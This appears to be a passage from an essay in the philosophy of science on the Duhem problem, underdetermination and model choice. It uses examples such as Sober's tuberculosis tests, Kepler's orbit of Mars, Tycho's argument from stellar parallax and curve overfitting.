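Bayesians also disagree about what the calculation should include. Michael Strevens argued in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001) that the standard solution begs the question against anyone who thinks the problem insoluble. An observation can change the probability of T in several ways, one of which is by showing that T and A are not both true. Strevens wanted to isolate that effect. In the Moon example, suppose an astronomer learns only that the first row of the table is false. The other three rows had probabilities of 0.36, 0.06 and 0.04, which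 add up to 0.46. The probability of T therefore falls to 0.36 / 0.46, or 0.78, and that of A to 0.06 / 0.46, or 0.13.

On this approach, the initial probabilities determine how much a failed prediction counts against the hypothesis and how much it counts against the auxiliary assumptions. Strevens concluded that scientists should test a hypothesis with the most probable auxiliary assumptions they can find, because otherwise a failed prediction will mostly discredit the assumptions.

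Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this makes the evidence irrelevant, since anyone could work out the final probabilities from the initial ones. Their counterexample, reported in *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger 2018), concerns a lottery. Let H be the claim that the winning ticket is numbered 1 to 5 or 11, and let A be the claim that it is numbered 4 to 9. Each covers six tickets, so they are equally probable. Then someone learns that the winner is numbered 1 to 3 or 6 to 9. This rules out tickets 4 and 5, the only ones H and A share, so H and A are not both true.

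If there are twelve tickets, H and A each begin with a probability of 0.5. Learning only that the winner is neither 4 nor 5 would leave ten tickets, four favourable to H and four to A, so each probability would fall to 0.4. The actual evidence leaves seven tickets, three favourable to H and four to A, so H falls to 0.43 and A rises to 0.57. H has one fewer favourable ticket than A because the evidence also ruled out ticket 11, which was favourable only to H.

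Strevens did not deny that such cases exist, and intended his method for situations where the evidence has no important effects of this other kind. The question is how common those situations are. In the Moon example, the method leaves out the fact that most rivals to Newton's theory did equally badly on the same evidence, which is why it gives T a probability of only 0.78, compared with Dorling's 0.897. The method may answer a sceptic on the sceptic's own terms, but it is a poor guide for astronomers because it excludes this fact, which was their best reason for continuing to trust Newton.

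### Two tuberculosis tests

Sober looked for a case in which nobody has to guess the initial probabilities. Two companies, one in Madison and one in Middleton, develop tests for tuberculosis. Each tries its test on 1,000 people known to have the disease and 1,000 known not to have it. The Madison test is positive for 997 of the ill people and 2 of the healthy ones. The Middleton test is positive for 990 of the ill people and 5 of the healthy ones.

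A patient called Newman takes one of the tests, but nobody knows which. The result is positive. The hypothesis concerns Newman's health, and the auxiliary assumption concerns which test was used. The table shows the *likelihood* of each combination, which is the probability of a positive result if that combination is true.

| | Madison test | Middleton test |
|---|---|---|
| Newman is ill | 0.997 | 0.990 |
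| Newman is healthy | 0.002 | 0.005 |

We can see what the result shows about Newman by comparing the two rows. A positive result on the Madison test is about 500 times as probable if Newman is ill as if he is healthy (997/2). On the Middleton test, it is 198 times as probable (990/5). The result is therefore strong evidence that Newman is ill, whichever test produced it.

Comparing the columns shows how the result bears on the test. If Newman is ill, the result barely favours Madison, by 997 to 990. If he is healthy, it favours Middleton by 5 to 2. So which test the result favours depends on whether Newman is ill, which nobody knows. Unless we have at least a probability that he is ill, the result favours neither test.

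None of this requires anyone to say how probable it was before the test that Newman has tuberculosis. Without that figure, we cannot calculate the probability that he has it now. If only one person in 10,000 like Newman had the disease, a positive result on the Madison test would be very strong evidence that he is ill, but it would raise the probability to only about 5 per cent.

Sober also considers the objection that doctors usually know which test they are using, and that the real auxiliary assumption is that the test is accurate. If Newman is ill, his positive result would change the estimated rate of positive results among ill people in the Madison trial from 997 in 1,000 to 998 in 1,001, which makes his result very slightly more probable. If he is healthy, it would change the rate among healthy people from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,001, which makes his result about one and a half times as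 probable. Both effects are tiny compared with the evidence about his health, because the company had already tested 2,000 people and he adds only one. One more result would matter much more if the company had tested only two people.

The method needs precise alternatives. "Newman is healthy" gives a definite probability to a positive result, but "Newton's theory is false" gives no definite probability to the Moon's motion, because it covers many theories and someone would have to decide how probable each one is. The problem Dorling met therefore returns when people compare a theory with everything else that might be true.

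Scientists often don't need to propose an alternative to an established law. When Adams and Le Verrier worked on Uranus, they kept Newton's law and compared the hypothesis that there were seven planets with the hypothesis that there were eight. Sober thinks this was reasonable because a new law would also have had to fit all the other observations that Newton's law explained, whereas much less depended on there being exactly seven planets. Quine would describe their choice as disturbing existing beliefs as little as possible, but Sober points out that it is also a matter of evidence.

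### Which holism does the example refute?

Sober argues against distributive holism, by which he means the claim that evidence about a hypothesis and an auxiliary assumption together never affects one of them differently from the other. Suppose Newman's doctor believed that Newman was healthy and that the test came from Madison. Together, those beliefs made a negative result 99.8 per cent probable, but the result was positive. This counts heavily against the belief about Newman's health and hardly at all against the belief about the test. One such case is enough to refute distributive holism, which is a claim about all cases. It also refutes the view that evidence never bears on the individual members of a group of beliefs.

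A holist can reply that Quine was defending neither of these. The falsification thesis concerns only deduction, and the doctor could not have deduced from a positive result that Newman was ill, because even the Madison test is sometimes positive for healthy people. Since Quine accepted statistical judgements of single statements, he had no reason to object to this kind of calculation. Verhaegh's reading of Quine supports this reply, and so does the example itself. Nor does the example refute the prediction thesis, since nobody can say how probable a positive result is for an ill patient without assuming something about the test.

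But the reply does not remove the whole disagreement. Quine often wrote as though whatever logic left open was settled by simplicity and by changing existing beliefs as little as possible. In Newman's case the frequencies of past results settle the matter without appeal to either. Sober adds that likelihoods do not depend on prior beliefs. They may favour a combination in which both of the doctor's beliefs are false, even when giving up one of them would restore consistency. This doesn't quite contradict Quine because, as Sober acknowledges, a likelihood measures evidence and is not a rule about what to believe. But it does show that evidence can settle more than Quine suggested.

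The holist is also right in some cases. Sober takes one from Hans Reichenbach that is close to Grünbaum's example of the measuring rods. A surveyor measures a triangle and finds that its angles add up to more than 180 degrees. Space may be curved, or it may be flat and full of forces that distort every measuring instrument in the same way. The result favours each of these combinations over flat space without such forces, but it does not favour either over the other. The surveyor therefore cannot tell from the result whether to give up the assumption that space is flat or the assumption that there are no such forces. Sober regards such cases as rare in science. That seems right for most laboratory work, although they are more common in disputes about the foundations of physics.

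Dietrich and Honenberger usefully separate what holists get right from what they get wrong. They distinguish two problems that people have called Duhem's. In the *logical* problem, people know only that the hypothesis H and the auxiliary assumptions A together led to a failed prediction, so they have no reason to blame one more than the other. In the *epistemic* problem, people also know something else about H or A, such as how well each has done in the past, and this problem can often be solved. Every solution they examine uses such information, whether it is Dorling's estimate of the rivals, Mayo's severe tests or the 4,000 people who took part in Sober's two trials.

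One of their cases, which the philosopher Lindley Darden studied, gives an example of the additional information. In 1905 Lucien Cuénot reported the results of crossing yellow hybrid mice. Yellow coats were dominant, so Mendel's theory of inheritance predicted three yellow offspring for every one of another colour. He found about 2.55, and he could never obtain a yellow mouse that bred true. Biologists blamed different parts of the theory. Cuénot suggested that sperm carrying the yellow factor did not fertilize eggs carrying it. Thomas Hunt Morgan doubted that any sperm or egg carries a factor for only one colour. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little blamed the unstated assumption that all embryos are equally likely to survive. If embryos that inherit yellow from both parents die, the ratio should be two to one.

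Cuénot's ratio was about halfway between two and three, so on its own it was weak evidence that a quarter of the embryos had died. But if they had, the litters should also have been small, and they were. The biologists could logically have blamed any part of the theory, but the small litters gave them a reason to blame one part in particular.

A holist may answer that the additional information needs support as well. The Madison company knew which of its 2,000 people were ill, presumably because doctors had examined them in some other way, and those examinations had their own auxiliary assumptions. This is true, but it doesn't bring back the logical problem, because people can check many auxiliary assumptions separately. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that scientists can measure how well an auxiliary assumption has stood up to tests, just as they do for the main hypothesis.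 According to Sober, Galileo tested his telescope on the flags of approaching ships and inscriptions on distant buildings, where he could find out independently whether he had seen correctly. When he then pointed it at Jupiter, what he saw was strong evidence that Jupiter has moons, but little or no new evidence about the telescope. People could still doubt whether an instrument that worked over a few miles would work for the planets, but that doubt concerned one assumption, and further observations could address it.

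Galileo's checks also show that someone can rely on an instrument without knowing why it works. Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, argues that Duhem's picture is wrong here. Duhem treated background theory as premises, which have to be true for an argument to be sound, whereas Dethier thinks scientists use it more like a tool, which has to be reliable. A false theory of lenses could still lead to a telescope that shows ships' flags correctly. If so, finding an error in the theory need not make anyone withdraw what they have learned with the telescope. The holist can still say that the astronomer relies on a further belief, that the telescope is reliable, but that single belief is much easier to check than a whole theory of optics.

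### Boge's argument about the parts of one hypothesis

Separate checks of this kind work when the doubtful statement is about an instrument or a patient. Boge argues that they do not help with the parts of a single general theory, because those parts may have no observable consequences of their own. He uses the word "part" for a meaningful claim that a hypothesis commits people to. James Clerk Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, for example, relate electric currents to electromagnetic fields, so they commit anyone who accepts them to the claim that such fields exist.

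The claim that fields of this kind exist does not predict anything by itself. To predict the reading of an instrument near a wire, a physicist also needs the equations, which describe what the fields do, and an account of what the symbols in the equations stand for. The measurement therefore supports the existence of the fields only by supporting the whole theory. Boge thinks the same holds outside physics. The theory of plate tectonics includes the claim that the Earth's crust consists of large, rigid plates. The shapes of the continents and the distribution of earthquakes are evidence for the plates only because the theory also claims that the plates move. He concedes that this case is less clear-cut than Maxwell's.

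His argument then runs as follows.

1. Evidence supports the parts of a general theory about the world only by supporting the whole.
2. The whole cannot be more probable than its least probable part.
3. So if the evidence does not make some part more probable, the whole can never become more probable than that part was to begin with.
4. Evidence for the whole makes a part more probable only if it does not support, at least equally well, some rival theory without that part.
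5. There usually is such a rival.
6. So a general theory usually cannot become more probable than people already thought its least probable part.

The second step is the limit that the epidemic model illustrated earlier. Evidence can make a whole more probable without making a given part more probable. In an example of Boge's, a part has a probability of 0.4 and the whole has a lower one. A piece of evidence raises the whole's probability to 0.4, the highest it can be while the part's stays at 0.4.

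Boge relies on history for the fifth step. Quantum electrodynamics later explained everything that Maxwell's theory had explained, but it described the fields differently. People can also misread their evidence. In the eighteenth century, John Needham and the Comte de Buffon saw bacteria moving in gravy they had boiled and sealed, and concluded that life had arisen from dead matter. Scientists now attribute the motion to the random impact of molecules. Boge concludes that scientists typically have no good reason to believe a general theory's claims about the world more strongly than they already believed its parts. He does not doubt that such theories are useful.

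The fourth step is too strong, at least as a claim about probability. Suppose some hens have disappeared, and a farmer thinks three explanations are equally likely: a fox came through the hole in the fence, a badger came through the hole, or a thief came through the gate. The farmer then finds untouched snow in front of the gate. This rules out the thief and raises the probability of each of the other two explanations from one third to one half. The probability that there was a fox therefore rises by the same amount, even though the fox is part of only one of the remaining explanations and the badger explanation has gained just as much.

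Boge could say that this rise is not confirmation, since he denies that every increase in probability confirms. But the limit in the second step is on probability, and the fox explanation is now more probable than any fox was that morning, so the conclusion does not follow. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that the farmer cannot be confident about the fox while the badger explains everything equally well. Similarly, a physicist should be cautious about a part of a theory if a rival theory succeeds just as often without it.

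*Selective realists* agree that scientists have often been wrong about parts of successful theories, but they recommend believing only the parts that contributed to the success and that later theories kept. Maxwell's equations survived, at least in form, when physicists replaced his theory with quantum electrodynamics. Much evidence supports both theories, and selective realists think the part the theories share deserves more confidence than either theory as a whole.

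Boge replies that nobody can test the shared part alone. Without an account of the fields, classical or quantum, the equations are only a pattern of symbols. So the realist must be treating the survival of the equations as evidence. Boge calls this evidence "meta-empirical" because it concerns the history of research, not currents or magnets. He argues that selective realists must either accept such evidence, which is controversial, or give up their position. He would give it up and keep using the equations as the best starting point available, without believing that they describe what is really there.

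The first option is not obviously a problem for the realist. If two witnesses disagree about nearly everything in a robbery but both mention a red car, a detective will take the car seriously, even though their agreement is a fact about the witnesses. The detective will take it less seriously if the witnesses had talked to each other beforehand. Physicists already knew Maxwell's equations when they built quantum electrodynamics, so the two theories are a little like witnesses who have talked. The survival of the equations is still some evidence for them, because physicists were free to drop them and had good reasons to drop much else. It would be stronger evidence if someone who had never heard of Maxwell had arrived at the same equations.

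## Preferring a model that better observations would overturn

The farmer with the missing hens ruled out a thief because the snow in front of the gate was untouched. Suppose a neighbour has not seen the snow but has heard, as the farmer has, that thieves robbed two other farms that week. The neighbour can reasonably think a thief is the most likely explanation, although anyone who had seen the snow would reject it. Something similar can happen with scientific models, and the argument for this has five steps.

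1. People judge how far the evidence supports a model by asking how well the model, together with their background beliefs, accounts for the observations they have.
2. Two people can have different observations without either of them having been careless.
3. An observation that only one of them has can reverse the order in which the evidence supports two models.
4. So the two people can rightly rank the same models differently.
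5. So someone can rightly prefer a model that they would have to reject if they had better observations.

To *prefer* a model here means to judge that the evidence supports it more strongly than its rivals. People can prefer a model without being confident that it is true. For example, the neighbour might give the thief a probability of 0.5, and the fox and the badger 0.25 each.

### Kepler's eight arcminutes

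Johannes Kepler began work on the orbit of Mars in about 1601 with a model in the style of the second-century astronomer Claudius Ptolemy. In it, Mars moves around a circle with the Sun slightly to one side of the centre. A point called the *equant* lies on the other side, and from there the planet would appear to move at a steady rate. Kepler had observations by the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe that were accurate to about 2 arcminutes.

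*Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of course notes from Tufts University, describes how Kepler fitted the circle to four observations in 70 rounds of trial and error, then checked it against eight more. The largest error in the direction of Mars was 2 arcminutes and 12 seconds, about as small as the observations could reveal. But the model gave the wrong distances between Mars and the Sun. To get the directions right, Kepler had put the centre of the circle about 0.61 of the way from the Sun to the equant, but the distances required a point nearly halfway, according to *From the epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's ellipse*. When he moved the centre to the halfway point, the directions went wrong by up to 8 arcminutes.

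Ptolemy had claimed an accuracy of no better than 10 arcminutes, so an error of 8 would not have troubled him, as Kepler himself said. Kepler wrote that "these eight minutes alone will have led the way" to the reform of astronomy, in the translation quoted in *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"* on the website Kepler's Discovery.

This error did not by itself refute the circle. Kepler had assumed both a circle and an equant, and he concluded that "one or the other or perhaps both are false", which is what Duhem would have allowed him to conclude. He gave up the equant first, partly because he could see no physical reason why a planet should move steadily about an empty point. He eventually replaced it with the rule that a line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. He kept the circle and again found errors of about 8 arcminutes, with Mars too far forward in one part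 of the orbit and too far back in another. This time he blamed the circle, and separate calculations of the planet's distance also pointed to an oval. He then tried a narrow ellipse, which missed by about the same amount in the opposite direction, as Whewell records in his history of science. An ellipse midway between the two curves, only 0.43 per cent narrower than it is long, removed the error.

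Kepler rejected the circle over an error of about 8 arcminutes, but it was the second error of that size, and he had already replaced the equant. Inaccurate observation could explain errors that large in Ptolemy's data, but not in Tycho's. If errors of observation follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 arcminutes, a correct model will miss an observation by 8 arcminutes or more about 42 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 2 arcminutes, that will happen about once in 16,000 observations.

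An astronomer with many poor observations might have done better than these figures suggest. If the errors are independent, the average of 25 measurements is five times as accurate as a single one, so 25 measurements accurate to 10 arcminutes would give an average accurate to 2. But a badly aligned instrument would give the same error every time, and averaging would not reduce it.

The case supports the argument somewhat indirectly, because observations good to 10 arcminutes would not have counted against either the circle or the ellipse. An astronomer who had thought of both and preferred the circle would have needed some other reason, such as the long success of circles in astronomy.

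### The missing shift of the stars

If you hold up a thumb and look at it with one eye and then the other, it seems to jump against the background. Similarly, if the Earth moves round the Sun, the stars should seem to shift slightly over a year, an effect astronomers call *annual parallax*. Timberlake (2012), in *Seeing Earth's Orbit in the Stars*, recounts that Nicolaus Copernicus, who proposed a moving Earth in 1543, knew that nobody had seen this shift and explained its absence by assuming that the stars were extremely far away.

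Tycho saw a difficulty with this, which *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory* (Graney, 2011) describes in detail. To the naked eye, a bright star looks like a small disc, and Tycho measured its width as about 2 arcminutes. He could have missed a yearly shift only if it was about 1 arcminute or less, so the Earth's whole orbit, seen from the star, would look at most 1 arcminute wide. Since the star looks 2 arcminutes wide from the Earth, it would have to be at least twice as wide as the orbit. On Tycho's figures it would be nearly 7,000 times as far away as the Sun and more than 400 times as wide. But if the Earth stood still, the stars could lie just beyond Saturn, and a bright one would be about four-fifths as wide as the Sun.

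Tycho proposed a system in which the planets go round the Sun while the Sun goes round the Earth. It predicts the same observations of the Sun, the Moon and the planets as Copernicus's system. Astronomers could therefore use the stars and few other things to choose between the two systems, and the stars favoured Tycho's. *Galileo between Jesuits* (2021) quotes the historian Albert Van Helden's verdict that Tycho's logic was "impeccable" and his measurements "above reproach". Copernicans had to accept that the stars were gigantic, and *Of Mites and Men* (2018) reports that Kepler did. Christoph Rothmann, a German Copernican, told Tycho that this was not absurd, since a great king should have a great palace and God was infinitely great.

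The mistake lay in an auxiliary assumption that both sides accepted, that a star is as wide as it looks. Jeremiah Horrocks watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades, a star cluster, and saw each star vanish instantly. A disc 2 arcminutes wide would have faded over several minutes as the Moon covered it. By the early eighteenth century, Edmond Halley was calling the apparent size of stars an "Optick Fallacy". In an 1836 encyclopaedia article that Graney quotes, the writer asks, "did Tycho reason wrong because he did not know a fact" that only the telescope could reveal? It seems clear that he did not, because his observations gave him a good reason to prefer his model, even though it was false.

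This case is stronger than Kepler's, because the poorer observations favoured the model that was further from the truth. Timberlake notes that Newton's *Principia* of 1687 had left little doubt that the Earth moves, and there was further evidence by 1729. But astronomers still lacked one observation that this motion implied, the parallax of a star, until Friedrich Bessel measured it for 61 Cygni in 1838. The shift he found was about a hundredth of the smallest that Tycho could have noticed.

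### Was the preferred model really better?

The ellipse was always closer to the truth than the circle, but someone could still rightly prefer the circle if the observations they had supported it better. Someone who turns down an even-money bet that a die will show six has judged correctly, even if it then shows six. Tycho's judgement was correct in the same sense. It is careless, though, to call the circle "the better model for Ptolemy" without explaining that it was better supported, because the path of Mars was no rounder in the second century than in the seventeenth.

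Another critic may accept the conclusion but deny that it has anything to do with Quine. Rudolf Carnap and many others held that people should judge a hypothesis by all the evidence they have, a rule known as the *principle of total evidence*. People with different evidence can reach different verdicts under this rule, even if each statement can be tested on its own.

For example, a bag contains either equal numbers of black and white balls or 60 per cent white ones, and in fact 60 per cent are white. Ann draws three balls, putting each one back, and gets two black and one white. That result has a probability of 0.375 if the colours are equal and 0.288 if 60 per cent are white, so she should regard it as weak evidence for equal numbers. Ben draws 300 balls from the same bag in the same way and gets 180 white and 120 black, which is about 420 times as probable if 60 per cent are white as if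 the colours are equal. Ann and Ben share all their auxiliary assumptions, and they rightly disagree because their observations differ.

Under holism, people can also reasonably disagree about the *same* observations if their background beliefs differ, as the two motorcycle owners did. Kepler's calculation depended on how accurate he believed Tycho's observations were. Another astronomer with the same table of positions could have kept the circle if he believed they were accurate only to 10 arcminutes. Tycho and Rothmann knew the same facts about the stars but disagreed about whether such enormous bodies were believable.

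A change in background beliefs can also change what an old observation shows. Once astronomers believed that the stars' discs were an illusion, Tycho's figure of 2 arcminutes was no longer evidence about how large the stars were, so it no longer counted against a moving Earth. This didn't require measuring the stars again, so comparing people only by how many observations they had would miss it.

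### Waiting for more evidence

A more cautious critic may say that someone who knows their observations are poor should suspend judgement or get better ones. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a mathematical argument for getting better ones. He proved that, on certain assumptions, a person who has to make a decision should always expect to do at least as well by first looking at free evidence as by deciding without it.

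Suppose a cyclist can take a short road over a bridge or a long road round the lake. The long road always takes 40 minutes. The short road takes 20 if the bridge is open and 60 if it is closed, because the cyclist has to turn back. The cyclist thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the bridge is open, so the short road will take 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36 minutes on average, and is the better choice. If the cyclist can find out whether the bridge is open before choosing a road, the journey will take 20 minutes when it is open and 40 when it is closed. The average is then 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 28 minutes, which is 8 minutes less than choosing the short road without checking.

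In general, let *a* stand for an action, *e* for a possible result of looking, and *EU* for expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Good's theorem is that

Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ max EU(*a*),

where the sum is over all the possible results and "max" picks out the best action available. The left side is what the person can expect if they look first and then choose, and the right side is what they can expect if they choose at once. The proof is short. Whatever the result, the person can still choose the action they would have chosen without looking, so they lose nothing on average by looking. They gain if some result would lead them to choose something better.

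The theorem assumes that the person will revise their probabilities correctly and that looking does not change the situation. It also holds only on average, so free observations can still mislead in a particular case, as Ann's three free draws from the bag slightly misled her.

Good's theorem supports the critic when evidence is easy to get. The neighbour who could walk over and look at the snow, but would rather go on blaming thieves, is not judging well. So the argument holds only if the person could not reasonably have obtained the missing observations. Tycho met this condition. Nobody had yet pointed a telescope at the stars, and even the observations he did make required an observatory that, according to Graney, took a share of Denmark's resources comparable to the share of United States resources that goes to NASA.

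But the theorem does not determine what anyone should think before the new evidence arrives. It is sensible to suspend judgement about whether a model is true, and perhaps Tycho should have been less sure that the Earth stood still. Suspending judgement does little to answer which model the evidence supports more, however. An astronomer who had to publish tables of Mars's positions for the next year also had to use some model to calculate them.

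### Does this lead to relativism?

Even if two people can rightly rank the same models in opposite orders, some rankings are mistaken given a person's observations and background beliefs. Ann, for example, would be wrong to say that her three balls favoured the bag with more white ones. People can also share their observations. If Ben shows Ann his 300 results, she has no good reason to keep her old opinion.

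Differences in background beliefs can be harder to remove, and they raise a more serious worry about relativism. The reply above assumes that Ann and Ben agree about how to reason from evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, against Laudan, that on Quine's view the principles of good reasoning are part of the web of belief, and so open to revision. Laudan had used such principles to exclude unreasonable ways of saving a theory. If two people followed different principles, each might be reasonable by their own standards, and it is hard to say what neutral standard could decide between them. Quine thinks human psychology keeps our principles fairly stable. Some sociologists of science hold instead that the principles depend on continuing agreement within a community, which they explain by social and political interests.

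Even if the evidence leaves a choice open, the sociologists still have to show from history that social interests determined it. The encyclopedia reports that many philosophers who take underdetermination seriously find the sociologists' case studies unconvincing. The dispute over the stars does not fit the sociologists' account particularly well. Tycho and Rothmann agreed on the geometry, the measurements and the absence of any visible shift. They disagreed about how strange a universe one should be prepared to accept, and later observations removed the need for giant stars.

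### Will better observations always settle the matter?

Both astronomical cases were examples of *temporary* underdetermination, in which the evidence leaves more than one theory open for the time being. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We know that they did not buy six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. A look in the shopping bag would show which. Underdetermination is *permanent* if no possible observation would decide between the theories.

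The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a well-known example of the permanent kind. Newton believed that the universe was at rest, but his laws predict the same observations if it is moving in one direction at any constant speed. Two such theories are *empirically equivalent*, meaning they have the same observable consequences. Better observations can therefore never overturn or support a preference for one over the other.

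### Quine on empirically equivalent theories

Quine did not think holism shows that every theory has an empirically equivalent rival, though people often assume it does. He considered the question in a 1975 paper, and Severo (2012), in *Confirmation Holism and Underdetermination in Quine's Thought*, explains that for Quine holism made the idea plausible but did not prove it. After a failed prediction, scientists can repair a theory in different ways, but the repaired theories will usually make different predictions about something else. Astronomers could have explained the path of Uranus with a new planet or a new law of gravitation, but only the first explanation predicted a planet that Galle could look for from Berlin.

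Quine also saw that two theories with the same observable consequences may be one theory in different words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of someone who swaps the words "molecule" and "electron" throughout a theory. The new version seems to contradict the old one, since it describes electrons as made of atoms. But neither word appears in any observation sentence, so the two versions imply the same observations, and a reader can turn one into the other by swapping the two words back.

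Quine left open whether a complete theory of the world must have an empirically equivalent rival that nobody could reconcile with it by reinterpreting its terms. He also wavered over whether people who found such a rival should call both theories true, which he called the "ecumenical" attitude, or only their own. Severo reports that he eventually settled for the latter. The choice would make no difference to what anyone should expect to observe.

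### Observable consequences can change

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that nobody can be sure that two theories will remain empirically equivalent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of their argument, scientists change their auxiliary assumptions as they learn more, and this changes what a theory implies about observations. They also build instruments that let them observe new things. Two theories that now agree about every observation may therefore come to disagree. This argument relies on the prediction thesis, so in this case holism makes permanent underdetermination less likely.

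The systems of Tycho and Copernicus are a good example. If the stars were far enough away, the two systems implied the same observations, at least as far as anyone could tell in 1600. Then in 1676 Ole Rømer estimated the speed of light. In 1725 Samuel Molyneux and James Bradley set up a telescope near London to look for parallax, and found that a star called Gamma Draconis did shift over the year, but three months out of step with what parallax would produce. Bradley eventually realised why. While light travels down a telescope, the moving Earth carries the telescope sideways, so an astronomer has to tilt it slightly forwards, as someone running through the rain tilts an umbrella. For a star directly overhead, the angle of tilt θ is given by

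tan θ = *v* / *c*,

where *v* is the Earth's speed and *c* is the speed of light. Bradley found a tilt of 20.2 seconds of arc, which meant that light travels about 10,210 times as fast as the Earth. This effect, the *aberration of starlight*, does not depend on how far away the star is. So the assumption of very distant stars, which had hidden the difference between the two systems, could not hide it here. A determined follower of Tycho could still have supposed that every star wobbled once a year by just the right amount, but would have had no explanation of why they all did so.

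Defenders of underdetermination have two replies to Laudan and Leplin. They can compare whole systems of belief, which include all the auxiliary assumptions, so that none are left outside to change. Or they can accept that a particular rival may not last, and say that a theory is still underdetermined if it has *some* equivalent rival at any given time. Both replies need a reason to think that such rivals usually exist. Most of the convincing examples come from highly mathematical physics. For instance, describing Newtonian gravity as a force or as a curvature of space and time gives the same predictions. Many philosophers do not think that a few such examples should make us doubt what we believe about, say, the causes of tuberculosis. As Philip Kitcher put it, "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider" how serious it is.

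As the lettuce example showed, theories that imply the same evidence need not be equally believable. Laudan and Leplin added that one may be more believable because it follows from a more general theory that has done well elsewhere. This seems right, and it fits well with holism, since what people know about one subject can then be evidence about another.

### Theories nobody has thought of

Kitcher's request assumes that scientists can think of the serious rivals. The philosopher Kyle Stanford doubts this. He thinks we should worry about underdetermination that is temporary but keeps returning. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, and later scientists have found a very different one that the old evidence supported just as well. His examples include the shifts from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to today's. Stanford concludes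 that our own best theories probably also have good alternatives that nobody has thought of yet.

The orbit of Mars shows how this can happen. An ellipse would have fitted Ptolemy's observations as well as his circles did, but he did not consider one and, without better observations, had little reason to. Stanford grants that history is only fallible evidence about the present. A new theory may also leave much of the old one nearly right. Kepler's ellipse for Mars differs from a circle by less than half of one per cent, although his account of *why* planets move as they do was new.

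If Stanford is right, people should be less confident that their best model is true, but they can still prefer it. Nobody can calculate where Mars will be using a rival that nobody has thought of. So his argument is a good reason to distinguish preferring a model from believing it, and to keep looking for alternatives even when the current model fits.

### Can simplicity break a tie?

When observations leave several theories open, scientists often appeal to *theoretical virtues*, such as simplicity, scope, explanatory power and agreement with other theories. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, discusses whether such virtues make a theory more likely to be true, in which case they could decide between the theories, or only more convenient to use. Quine's maxims raise the same question, but he would not have accepted the contrast. He thought that choosing beliefs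 by simplicity and similar considerations "at bottom, is what evidence is".

Tulodziecki argues that even a proven link between the virtues and truth would not settle most real disputes, because serious rivals all have virtues. In the astronomy of 1600, for example, Tycho's universe had stars, planets and a Sun of similar sizes, and he thought this harmony was a strong reason to accept it. Kepler wanted the Sun to drive the planets, which was easier to imagine if they all went round it, including the Earth. Each system was simpler in one respect and stranger in another. Tulodziecki concludes that virtues can decide between some rivals but not others, depending on whether they help scientists with the questions they are trying to answer at the time.

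Simplicity does have a clear advantage when one theory is another theory with something added. Suppose someone adds to Newton's laws the claim that the whole universe is moving north at 10 kilometres an hour. The laws and the claim together cannot be more probable than the laws alone, just as the epidemic model could not be more probable than one of its parts. Since the added claim makes no difference to what anyone will observe, a physicist can drop it and lose nothing. This reasoning does not assume that the world is simple. Stanford treats van Fraassen's example in much the same way, as he thinks a sensible follower of Newton should make no claim about how fast the universe as a whole is moving.

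The same rule does not help someone who prefers a circle to an ellipse. A circle is an ellipse that is as wide as it is long, so "Mars moves in an ellipse of some kind" must be at least as probable as "Mars moves in a circle", although the circle is simpler. An astronomer can still think an exact circle more probable than all the other ellipses together, but needs a reason, such as the old background belief that planets naturally move in circles, which turned out to be false. Someone with poor observations may still do well to calculate with the circle, because simpler models sometimes predict better, but that would not be a reason to believe that Mars moves in one.

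## Why a simpler, false model can predict better when data are few

An astronomer with rough observations may be right to use a circle, only for prediction, even after learning that planets move in ellipses. This differs from Tycho's case, because he had evidence for his system. Statisticians have worked out when it makes sense to predict with such a false model, and Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober drew philosophers' attention to their results in 1994.

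### Fitting a curve too closely

Copernicus described each planet's path by combining circles, with smaller ones (epicycles) riding on a larger one. Forster (2006) asks in *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success* why Kepler's laws counted as an improvement. The reason can't be a closer fit to the observations, because some combination of circles fits them better than Kepler's ellipses do. Adding an epicycle never makes the best available fit worse, since an astronomer can give the new circle a radius of zero. With enough epicycles, an astronomer can match any finite set of observed positions as closely as they like, while Kepler's ellipses match them only approximately.

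In this branch of statistics, a model is a family of curves with *adjustable parameters*, numbers that the model leaves open. The straight-line model, *y* = *a* + *bx*, contains every straight line, and choosing values for *a* and *b* picks out one of them. The *fitted* model is the curve in the family that makes the data in hand most probable, and the model's fit is how well that curve fits those data. The predictive accuracy of the whole family is how well, on average, the curve fitted to old data predicts new data from the same source.

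*Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework* (Sober, 2002) gives the example of two large populations of corn plants. Nobody could believe that their average heights are exactly equal. A scientist measures some plants from each and finds averages of 62 and 64 inches. The true model, in which the populations differ, predicts 62 inches for one and 64 for the other, while the false model, in which they are the same, predicts 63 for both. Suppose individual plant heights have a standard deviation of 4 inches and the scientist measured eight plants from each population. The false model will predict better, on average, if the true averages differ by less than 2 inches, because an average of eight plants is rather uncertain and the false model uses all sixteen.

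*Overfitting* means adjusting a model so closely to the data that it follows their accidental features, or *noise*, and so predicts new data worse.

### Ten cars or a hundred

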